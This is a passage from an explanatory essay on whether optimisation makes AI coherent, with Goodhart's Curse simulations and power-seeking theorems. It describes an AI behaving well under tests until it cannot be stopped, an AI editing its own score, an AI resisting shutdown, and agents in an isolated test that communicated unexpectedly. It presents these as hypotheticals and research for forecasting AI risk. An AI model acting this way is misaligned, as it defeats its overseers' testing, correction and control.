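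Xu and Rivera used randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions per state, which allow 1,048,576 policies. They trained a program to tell reward-seeking policies from random ones. A policy's score is the program's estimated odds that it is reward-seeking, so a probability of 80% gives a score of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Reward-seeking policies did this less and tended to reach states from which many others were accessible.

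The score depends on which rewards we consider likely. A robot built for one unusual purpose could pursue it perfectly and still score low if few of the random rewards favour what it does. Xu and Rivera also tried a version that rewards only a few states or moves, because an agent then has to look further ahead to earn anything.

The researchers took a first step towards testing language models with Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every piece of a text and others to predict only one or ten randomly chosen pieces, as a rough counterpart to frequent and rare rewards. A second program could partly use the copies' internal activity to distinguish them, even when the researchers had trained them on a different set of maths problems. The training method therefore leaves detectable traces in a model, but the copies never had to choose between actions in pursuit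 of a goal.

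## Whether optimisation makes an AI coherent over the options that matter

We can't learn from these tests how a far more capable AI would behave, so the prediction about advanced AI still depends mainly on the three-step argument. The argument is that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies if no utility function fits it, that a sufficiently advanced AI won't follow such strategies, and that some utility function will therefore fit a sufficiently advanced AI. Each premise has to be stated relative to a set of options, and the argument is valid only if the set is the same in both.

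### The premises with their options filled in

If the set contains every possible lottery and every possible series of offers, the first premise is at its strongest, because for almost any conflict in an agent's preferences we can describe offers that would turn it into a loss. But philosophers disagree about whether incomplete preferences lead to losses, and nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing to one involves an agent that will pay a penny to remove a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a trillion. Some of these trades may be unwise, but each one lowers the agent's risk. An AI that regarded one outcome as infinitely bad could behave like this and never take a sure loss.

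The second premise is much less secure over this set. An advanced AI would have to avoid losing in every describable series of offers, including the scheme with a coin and an urn that makes people who dislike ambiguity lose. A training run contains a limited number of situations, and most possible series of offers will never come up during training or afterwards. The theorems don't guarantee that training will remove an AI's vulnerability to losses that never occur.

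If we count only the offers an AI receives, the second premise becomes plausible, because real losses show up in somebody's accounts. But the first premise then becomes doubtful. Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI to buy 200 products, and suppliers have offered swaps for 300 of the 19,900 possible pairs. The AI prefers coffee A to coffee B, B to C, and C to A. Suppliers often offer to replace C with B, or B with A, for a small fee, but none has ever offered to replace A with C. The AI therefore never pays to trade its way back to C, so its conflicting preferences cost the hotel nothing, and the ranking A, B, C fits every choice it has made about coffee.

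An AI that has traded for years without losing money may still have conflicting preferences over swaps it hasn't been offered. This one would pay to switch from A if a new supplier offered C. A consultant might wrongly predict that it would keep A, reasoning that an agent with conflicting preferences would have lost money, that this AI has lost none, and that its preferences must therefore be consistent. The mistake is to apply the first premise to all the swaps that suppliers could offer, and the second only to the swaps they did offer.

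If both premises are about the 300 swaps, they show only that some ranking fits those swaps. With lotteries, we can't conclude even that much. No utility function fits the taxi passenger's choices from three menus of lotteries, although nobody could use those menus to lead the passenger through a cycle of choices.

### Mistakes that people could predict

Arbital defends a more careful version of the argument, in which perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent. Suppose an AI puts the chance that a difficult theorem is true at 40%. Someone then asks for the chance that both the theorem and a certain lemma are true. The lemma suggests a proof of the theorem, so the AI answers 50%. Two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either is alone, so a person comparing the answers would see an inconsistency, although the AI did nothing foolish in giving either one.

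Even an advanced AI may make slips like this, but Arbital claims that people won't be able to predict any specific, large violation. If a person can work out that an AI is about to waste money on circular taxi rides, the AI should be able to work it out too. A loss big enough for people to notice is also big enough to be worth preventing. The claim covers far less than all possible lotteries, but it includes some offers that nobody has made yet. If the hotel's AI were advanced enough, it would notice the circle in its coffee preferences before any supplier did.

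Arbital concedes that an advanced AI might not be coherent, for several reasons. An inconsistency that could never lead to a worse outcome might remain visible because removing it wouldn't be worth even a little computing power. The process that makes an AI powerful might leave one kind of incoherence in place, as long as the AI tolerates it too. Developers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power and preventing it from modifying itself. And there could be something better than expected utility theory that nobody has discovered. Arbital therefore advises against relying on the coherence of advanced AI in a safety plan without further safeguards.

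The Go program KataGo suggests that the loophole for fixed algorithms is real, because people who have learned the ring attack can predict that KataGo will fail to save its stones. KataGo can't rewrite itself, so it doesn't refute Arbital's claim. But many other AI systems can't rewrite themselves either, so the loophole may apply widely.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* develops the same idea into a definition. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you, within a domain, if

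EU(the agent's strategy) ≥ EU(s) for every available strategy s in that domain that you can think of,

where EU is expected utility by the agent's own preferences. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, for example. But you shouldn't expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high, because it could have made the same correction itself.

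Share prices are close to epistemically efficient relative to most people. Anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% monthly changes in the share prices of large American companies is almost certainly wrong. A chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to a casual player, who should assume that a strange-looking move has a good reason behind it. Companies aren't efficient in this way. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, because many investors had long seen that keeping the executive was a mistake but had no way to profit from correcting it. One reader of the entry guessed that when Google Maps seems to be sending you on a stupid route, there is about a 40% chance that it really is.

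The definition mostly helps to predict what an AI won't do. Suppose someone says that an AI built to make paperclips will buy a factory and make a million paperclips, and you can see that leasing two factories would produce two million. You can then predict that the AI won't buy the factory, unless one of the estimates is wrong. It might not lease two factories either, because it may have thought of something better.

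Arbital notes that an efficient agent must be able to search at least as wide a space of strategies as people can. The chess program is efficient relative to the casual player only over legal moves, not over everything the player could do with the laptop. An AI can be efficient relative to people and still waste a great deal without anyone noticing. If no human has thought of the plan that yields 20 units each of food and fuel, an AI that gets 6 of each can be efficient relative to all of humanity while getting 30% of what it could have had.

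In the comments, a critic objected that hardly any concern about AI depends on such a strong property, since a system can be dangerous even if it is smarter than people in only some ways. The reply conceded that people often assume more efficiency than their conclusions require, but defended the idea as a quick answer to stories in which a brilliant AI overlooks an obvious plan. Another reader tried to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything, arguing that it could predict any error in its answers that people could, and would correct it. This assumes that the AI is better than people at predicting its own errors, but KataGo, which is superhuman at Go, still rates some hopeless positions as winning.

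### How strong is the pressure?

Katja Grace argues in her essay for AI Impacts that a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviours more common without ruling any out. Shah's point that every behaviour maximises some utility function is about logical possibility, whereas forecasting involves judging which behaviours are likely.

An agent may also be in conflict with itself even if an outsider can explain everything it does. Grace imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An outsider could explain both couples' behaviour equally well by saying they want to stay parked. But the second couple has a reason to change, and will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, an AI with conflicting preferences may have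 a reason to revise them even if some utility function fits its behaviour so far.

Grace sees three sources of pressure towards coherence: the process that makes the AI, the AI's own efforts, and selection among AI systems. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. You and the AI could have done better together, so you have a reason to fix the AI even if the purchase was right by the AI's own values.

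She doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are. People still make inconsistent choices in Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, but computers have sometimes quickly gained abilities that took humans that long to develop. Some pressures may even favour apparent inconsistency, since hypocrisy can benefit social animals.

Grace also doubts that an incoherent agent must, by its own standards, want to become coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1 in some trades, and between an apple and $2 in others. It will swap one apple for $2 and the $2 for two apples, so it is implicitly indifferent between one apple and two. After ten rounds it has 1,024 apples, and is implicitly indifferent between those and the original one. The agent can't work out from these preferences which of its two prices to drop. Grace guesses that such agents often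 do want to reform in practice, but leaves open how they would do it.

The philosopher Adam Bales accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence, but expects the disadvantages of becoming more coherent to outweigh the benefits before an AI becomes fully coherent. He argues partly that exploitable preferences do no harm unless someone exploits them, and that person would have to know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means to do so. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Even an AI with perfectly consistent preferences would be open to fraud and threats. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Bales's argument.

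Bales also points to company boards. Suppose two of a board's three members prefer plan X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This can happen even if each member has a consistent ranking. A board that decides by majority vote then has circular preferences. Companies face strong competition and many still use majority votes, so either circular preferences seldom do them much harm or voting has advantages that make up for the harm.

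Coherence also has drawbacks. The work of removing inconsistencies could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of the stock market. Coherence also requires computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can make choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time while faithfully maximising the function. The agent can either approximate its utility function and accept some inconsistencies, or satisfy the axioms and give up on getting anywhere near the best result. In an extreme case, an agent that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet is perfectly consistent and needs almost no computing power, but is useless for any other purpose.

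Bales concludes that AI will probably move closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in situations that come up often or carry a serious risk of exploitation. Grace could accept most of this. They seem to differ mainly in how far they expect the pressure to move AI in that direction, and neither has a way to measure it.

### What training, competition and self-modification act on

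Training acts only on situations that come up in training, and only through the score that developers give. Suppose an AI has two flaws. One lowers its score by 5% in every tenth task, or 0.5% on average. The other makes it lose everything in one task out of 10 million. Training steadily pushes against the first flaw, but over a million training tasks, there is only about a 10% chance that the second will appear even once. If the finished AI then handles a billion tasks, the second flaw will appear about 100 times. Training also doesn't penalise failures that leave the score unchanged, so if the AI has goals of its own, it could be very bad at pursuing them and still get full marks.

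An AI in competition faces the situations that its rivals and customers create, and it only has to do better than those rivals. The poker programs of 2016 played each other nearly evenly, but a different kind of opponent could win enormous amounts from each of them. A competitive market can even protect an inconsistent agent, according to economic research that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. For example, if only one supplier knows about the hotel AI's circular preferences, that supplier can charge $5 for every swap. If ten suppliers know, they may undercut one another until the fee barely covers the cost of delivery. The AI then loses much less and has less reason to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite work showing that preferences inconsistent with expected utility theory can survive natural selection.

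An AI that modifies itself could consider a much wider set of options, including offers nobody has made yet. It could look for possible losses among all the options it can represent, as Omohundro expected. But Bales notes that an AI may not want to remove its own inconsistencies. Suppose the hotel's AI designs a successor that ranks coffee A above B and B above C. The successor will pay to replace C with A. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor would be paying for a worse coffee. The original AI would have to weigh this against the money it would lose by repeatedly paying to swap among the three coffees, which depends on how often it expects to be offered all three swaps.

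### Counting down and counting up

These pressures are all supposed to remove waste. The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, calls the absence of waste "counting-down coherence", because it is measured by starting with a perfectly efficient agent and subtracting every missed opportunity and internal conflict.

"Counting-up coherence" starts instead with a rock, which can't do anything, and counts up an agent's abilities and how well they work together. A farmer raises the harvest by rotating crops, changing the irrigation schedule and spreading fertiliser. A building crew digs trenches, pours concrete and puts up a frame, which wouldn't shelter anyone separately but together lead to a house. An observer can see this kind of coherence without knowing the best possible farm or house.

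Some failures count against both kinds. Suppose you hold an object that is much heavier at one end. Your hand adjusts its grip to keep the object level, so in some sense you know where the weight is. But you might still set the object down with its heavy end over the edge of a table, because the object looks symmetrical. The part of your mind that chose where to put it didn't have the information that guided your hand.

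tsvibt argues that an agent with more counting-up coherence makes fewer errors that an onlooker can point out, so enough of it begins to look like counting-down coherence. This seems right if the task stays the same. But a new ability also gives an agent new options, and it may use them badly. Someone who learns to drive can reach more places than before, and can also waste an afternoon in traffic.

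### Infants, adults and orcas

In February 2026, users of the online forum LessWrong made a similar distinction while discussing the post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, which criticised the study of whether language models make consistent mistakes. One commenter suggested using "relative coherence" for how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, and "absolute coherence" for its ability to put many things together. As an infant, the commenter had perhaps five possible actions and used them well to get food when hungry and sleep when tired, but as an adult had far more and was probably missing opportunities everywhere.

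As a made-up example, suppose an infant gets 9 units of what it wants, and no small change in how it uses its five actions would get it more than 10. An adult gets 4,000 units but could get 10,000. The infant's relative coherence is 90% and the adult's is 40%, although the adult gets over 400 times as much. An adult's actions can also conflict in many more ways, since five actions make 10 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. This may help explain the observation, cited by Bales, that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory.

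The measure depends on what counts as a small rearrangement. If we allowed larger changes, such as moving to another country or learning a new profession, the adult's score would probably fall much further than the infant's.

The same commenter warned that low relative coherence is not a good argument against AI risk. Orcas starting a civilisation would be much safer living next to a tiny worm than next to humans, even if the worm were relatively more coherent. People can build a road through an anthill without perfectly consistent preferences, as long as they are far more capable than the ants and want something different. The commenter found this mistake understandable, because many arguments for AI risk emphasise something called coherence.

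This warning seems right, but it makes the coherence theorems less important to the case for AI risk. If an AI with many inconsistencies could still be extremely dangerous, then the danger depends mainly on what the AI can do and what it wants, and the theorems don't establish either of these.

### Long tasks

Another commenter in the same discussion thought the distinction might not matter much in practice. They agreed that an AI could become very capable without becoming coherent over long periods. For example, developers could improve all of its problem-solving skills except the ability to break a new problem down into ones it can already solve. It might then be better than most people at most tasks but stuck on anything really new. But the commenter argued that AI companies are trying to build systems without this weakness, and that solving new problems through long chains of steps requires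 coherence over time.

A calculation supports this. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance at each step of permanently losing track of what it is doing. It will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish the longer task half the time, it would have to reduce the risk to about 0.07% per step, either by making fewer mistakes or by noticing and correcting more of them.

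People often cite time horizons as evidence that AI is gaining this kind of coherence. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes in January, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Stronger models have appeared since. METR notes that a model's time horizon can differ between domains by orders of magnitude, so a model that can stick to a long programming task might not manage an equally long task of another kind. The measure also depends on how hard the tasks are, so a model that could work for a year without losing track would still have a ten-minute time horizon if it lacked the skill for anything harder than ten-minute tasks.

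A long task requires an AI to coordinate its actions within that task, but not to have one goal across all its tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe tools such as theorem provers and robot vacuums as "locally coherent" at best, because people use them for different purposes in different settings and don't want them to affect much beyond each job. They acknowledge that companies also want general assistants that keep running from one task to the next and can represent themselves and their users. But even such an assistant could spend one month building tax software for one firm and the next month building a rival product for another, and work steadily towards each goal without having a preference about which firm wins.

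## How an AI's behaviour can change when it gains options

An assistant that works steadily towards its current goal could still surprise its owner if it gains new options, such as access to a bank account or a faster computer. The goal may stay the same, but the best way to achieve it may now be something the assistant couldn't do before. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes how an AI might be helpful while it has few options and harmful once it has many. This risk doesn't depend on any pressure towards coherence, because the AI can be equally coherent before and after it gains the new options.

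### A good policy from a short list, a bad one from a long list

Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. When it gets control of simple robots, it discovers that it can tickle people, and the programmers stop it. Later it learns that heroin also makes people smile. Eventually it can build molecular machines, and it turns everything within reach into microscopic smiley faces.

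The condition for such a disaster involves two utility functions. U is the AI's own. V measures what people value, and is zero if nobody runs the AI. Let Π₁ be the policies that the AI can invent and understand early on, and Π₂ the wider set that it can invent and understand later. Write π₁ for the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and π₂ for the one in Π₂. Extra options lead to disaster if

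E[V | π₁] > 0 and E[V | π₂] < 0.

At first, the AI and its programmers both expect its policy to benefit people. Later, the AI adopts a new policy that it expects to harm people, because that policy produces more smiles. The AI's set of options can widen when it gains a new tool or thinks of a new use for an old one.

An AI that wanted people to be happy would also do its work well if that were the only way to please anyone, so someone who saw only the early choices couldn't tell it apart from the AI that wants smiles. When the agent chose P2 from three plans, its weights were similarly uncertain until a fourth plan appeared. Here the new option is giving people heroin, and the AI may already be doing that by the time its choice shows which explanation is right.

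### Can testing settle the matter?

The philosopher John Danaher objected that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only if it proved friendly. Arbital compares this to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about the next draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different one. The second barrel may resemble the first, so the tests still provide some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether we have a particular reason to think the barrels differ, and a large set of new options gives us one.

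A second problem arises if the AI understands its programmers. Suppose it could give people heroin today and get 20,000 smiles before the programmers rewrote its goal, or behave well until nobody could stop it and then expect billions of smiles. Behaving well until then maximises its expected utility, even though giving people heroin is already an option. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. The programmers expect V to be positive under the current policy, while the AI already expects it to be negative in the long run.

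Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a possible con man. Someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday, you test them by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. An honest donor and a con man would both hand them over, so you can't tell which one you're dealing with. Danaher worried that no evidence could then clear an AI of suspicion. Yudkowsky replied that short-term behaviour can't, but that a permanent record of the AI's thinking might, if the record began before the AI first thought of hiding anything.

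The comparison is convincing for an AI that has a long-term goal, can tell that it is being tested and can control what it reveals. If any of these conditions is not met, the AI's behaviour in tests is ordinary evidence from the first barrel.

### Picking the best of many

Arbital also describes Goodhart's Curse, a general reason to expect trouble from a longer list of options. If U is an imperfect estimate of V, the option with the highest U will tend to be one that U overrates, and this gets worse as the list grows. We can measure the damage in a simple model. Every option has a true value and an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI sees only the sum of the two, and picks the option with the highest sum out of n.

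Since true value and error vary equally, each makes up half of the winning score on average. If m(n) is the average size of the largest of n standard normal draws, then

average true value of the pick = average error of the pick = m(n) ÷ √2.

With 10 options, the average error is about 1.1. With 1,000 options, it is about 2.3, so Goodhart's Curse is real. But the true value of the AI's choice also rises from 1.1 to 2.3, so people are still better off letting it choose from the longer list, even though it falls further short of the best option available, by about 0.9 instead of 0.5. This is still true if the errors are three times as large, although the true value then rises only from about 0.5 to 1.0.

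Extra options alone therefore don't produce a disaster in this model. To get one, we have to change the errors. Suppose one option in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 100 to its error, such as a bug that lets the AI edit its own score. In one version, the flaw leaves the true value alone. In another, it also takes 10 off the true value. This table shows the average true value of the pick:

| Options | Normal errors only | Rare flaw, harmless | Rare flaw, harmful |
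|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | −5.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 | −7.7 |

The chance that at least one option has the flaw is 1% with 10 options and 63% with 1,000, and the AI always picks a flawed option if there is one. A developer who tested the AI on lists of 10 would probably see nothing wrong in either version. If we count an average option as no better or worse than not running the AI, only the harmful flaw leads to a context disaster.

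### Which errors are dangerous?

The harmless flaw does less damage on a list of a million options because about 1,000 of them share it, and the AI picks the highest-scoring of those. This recovery happens only because every flaw is the same size. If there are always rarer and larger flaws to find, longer lists will keep including larger ones. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are common enough for this to happen.

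Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study how the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, assuming that errors are independent of true value. If errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, this average approaches that of an option picked at random. If large errors instead become rare very quickly, as they do in a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

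Heavy tails make selection useless in this result, but that meets Arbital's condition only if the average option is harmful. That seems quite possible when the options are powerful. A random set of instructions to a chemical plant would probably do more harm than leaving the plant alone. Selection can also lead to harm when the options with the largest errors have low true values, as in the last column of the table.

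A link between error and true value can spoil the result even without heavy tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. A mediocre option is then much more likely to get a very high score through error than another option is to have a true value that high, so a high threshold selects mostly mediocre options. They say that the average true value approaches 0, but it approaches 1, because options near the top of the mediocre range need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Either way, it stops growing. Some links are harmless. If the error were always half the true value, the scores would be exaggerated but would still rank every option correctly.

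To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are programs that score text during the training of language models. The scores looked light-tailed overall, and an automated search for text with extreme scores found none high enough to matter, though it could cover only a tiny part of the possible text. They think real errors probably aren't independent of true value, and they suspect this dependence is why training too hard against small reward models made results worse in earlier experiments. For language models, such dependence therefore looks like a more immediate worry than heavy tails. A program that trades shares might have both problems, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

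### Counting the futures an action keeps open

An AI may also seek options. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a formal theory of when the best policies tend to do this. The model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that follows the best policy for collecting rewards over time. A state gives the agent power if the agent could do well from there under a wide range of reward functions.

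Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good collects the same reward over and over, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If it could choose among ten such states, its power would be 10/11.

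Turner and colleagues determine which choice is best under most goals by assigning a set of rewards to the states in every possible order. Suppose an agent that cares only about the long run can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutting down is best in 6 of them, and entering the room is best in the other 18. If the room had 99 states, shutting down would be best in only 1% of cases.

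Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the general theorem with its conditions. One action is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as a second action if two conditions hold. The first is that the futures open after the first action include a copy of the futures open after the second, apart from the names of the states. The other is that no third action leads to any of the states that these two lead to. The theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to policies that real systems learn for later work.

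Thorstad's main objection is that counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting one sheep, counting two sheep and so on. If Dreamland has 99 states and the room still has three, going to Dreamland is best in 97% of arrangements. If such counts predicted behaviour, we could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Someone might reply that a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states is little guide to what the agent will do in the room either.

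This is a strong objection to counting states. As with the apples on Mondays and Tuesdays, the answer depends on how finely we describe outcomes. But the objection doesn't show that an AI would accept being switched off, because Omohundro's chess robot would still have its reason to stay on however many states we counted.

Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help an AI achieve its goals, that the AI will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The third matters most for the risk argument. For example, money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

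### Random goals and realistic choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent AI called Sia if its desires were random. By random, he means that we expect every possible world to satisfy Sia equally well, that Sia is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and that learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about the others. In any single decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. If the only choices are to seize resources or to leave them alone, the chance of each is 50%.

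Gallow describes outcomes so fully that they include the choice itself. Sia may want to calculate digits of π but also dislike interrupting the calculation to collect everyone's atoms, even if those atoms would be useful. Gallow calls decisions described this way grand-world decisions, adapting Savage's term, and thinks they are the right kind to consider because real agents live in the real world.

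He does find three biases. One is that, if Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Another is that, in many decisions, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the reasoning behind this kind of prediction, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

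The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees one of five prizes each day and can take it or wait for the next. The first prize has only a one in five chance of being its favourite, so Sia has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. This bias differs from a desire to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia can stick to a plan and all else is equal, it will probably choose roulette.

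Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in a decision with finitely many steps and outcomes. He also assumes that its utility function is random, with no outcome more likely than another to be a favourite and no pattern of preferences ruled out, except that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one choice gives access to every lottery that another does, and to others as well, the agent is more likely to take the choice with more lotteries. If that choice expands the set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it.

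Few real choices are like this, because most actions close off something, as Tarsney accepts. If we describe outcomes as fully as Gallow does, no choices are like this, because each outcome includes the choice that led to it and so can't follow from both choices. Tarsney has weaker results for sets that match only after we relabel the outcomes. But he also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices and still predict what a random agent would tend to do.

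His proof uses two kinds of agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two choices. The first choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that finds nine outcomes fine and one terrible is certain to get a fine outcome with the first choice, but has only a 92% chance with the second. An agent that cares about just one outcome has an 11% chance of getting it with the first choice and a 25% chance with the second. So which choice gives more useful power depends on whether the agent is easy to please.

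In a small example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent can take one of three paths, and the probability that a particular path is best similarly depends on how rewards are distributed. If every reward is 0 or 1 with equal chances, the probability is about 42%. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it ranges from nearly 50% for an agent that cares almost entirely about the near future to about 33% for a very patient one.

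Tarsney thinks the idea of power-seeking predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximisers would find such power tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without it or getting it required very large sacrifices. He thinks the idea may predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where none can get close to such power and trying is risky.

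Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all study agents that choose optimally by some reward or utility function. People sometimes justify this assumption with coherence arguments, but Tarsney says he is sceptical of those. The theorems on power can't supply the justification that coherence arguments fail to give, because the theorems already assume that agents choose optimally.

### What an AI learns may carry over

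An AI's goals are not chosen at random. Thorstad says he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that he could not easily have become someone with the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of ways to rearrange his values, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. An AI that learned its values from reasonably good training might also keep them when it gains options.

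What an AI learns in training may not carry over well to new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures become less likely as systems train in a wider range of situations. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and said its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

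That answer is good evidence that the model understood what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it could actually run the experiment. The chest-opening agent understood chests well enough but had the wrong goal. An AI planning a treacherous turn would also give the same answer as a harmless one. Still, this reply rightly moves the argument from counting possible goals to asking which goals training produces, a question people can investigate.

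### Giving an AI fewer options

Another reply is to limit the AI's options. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for building advanced AI as a collection of services with narrow tasks, instead of a single agent with broad goals. For example, a translation service that can only return text doesn't need a bank account and can't open one.

Limiting an AI's options can reduce the true value it achieves. In the selection model, if errors are normal, an AI limited to 10 options gets less than half the true value it could get from 1,000. With the rare harmful flaw, true value peaks at about 1.1, when the list has roughly 25 to 30 options, and a far longer list would wipe out everything the AI had gained. In practice, nobody knows how common such flaws are, so nobody can calculate the right length.

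Developers of language models often use a softer limit, which penalises a model during training for behaving too differently from its original version. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if scoring errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a worthless answer once in a trillion conversations, and the scoring program mistakenly gives that answer a billion points. A new version that gives the answer once in a million conversations raises its average score by 1,000. It behaves normally the rest of the time, so the penalty is tiny. Training won't necessarily find such a version, but the penalty does little to rule it out.

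A short list of options also helps only if it is complete. METR's investigation in August 2026 found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another during a security test, which is evidence that agents can have options their evaluators didn't plan for.

### What a forecaster should list

Suppose the hotel chain that uses an AI to buy coffee now wants to let it sign contracts and pay suppliers. So far, it has only chosen from a list of offers, and it has reliably picked good ones. Before predicting that it will go on doing so, a forecaster should write down:

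- The options the AI had while people were watching it, including any it could have found without their knowledge.
- The options it will gain, whether from new tools, from a more capable model or from contact with other agents. Signing contracts, for example, would let it negotiate terms that no supplier had offered before.
- The goals that explain its past choices equally well but favour different things now. An AI that wants low costs and one that wants low invoice totals would have chosen the same coffee, but only the second would agree to hidden fees.
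- The ways its score could be wrong about the new options, how large the errors could get, and whether the largest ones would come with real harm.
- How much power it could realistically gain, and what it would have to risk or give up to get it.
- Any evidence about its goals besides its behaviour, such as records of its reasoning, and whether it could have tampered with them.
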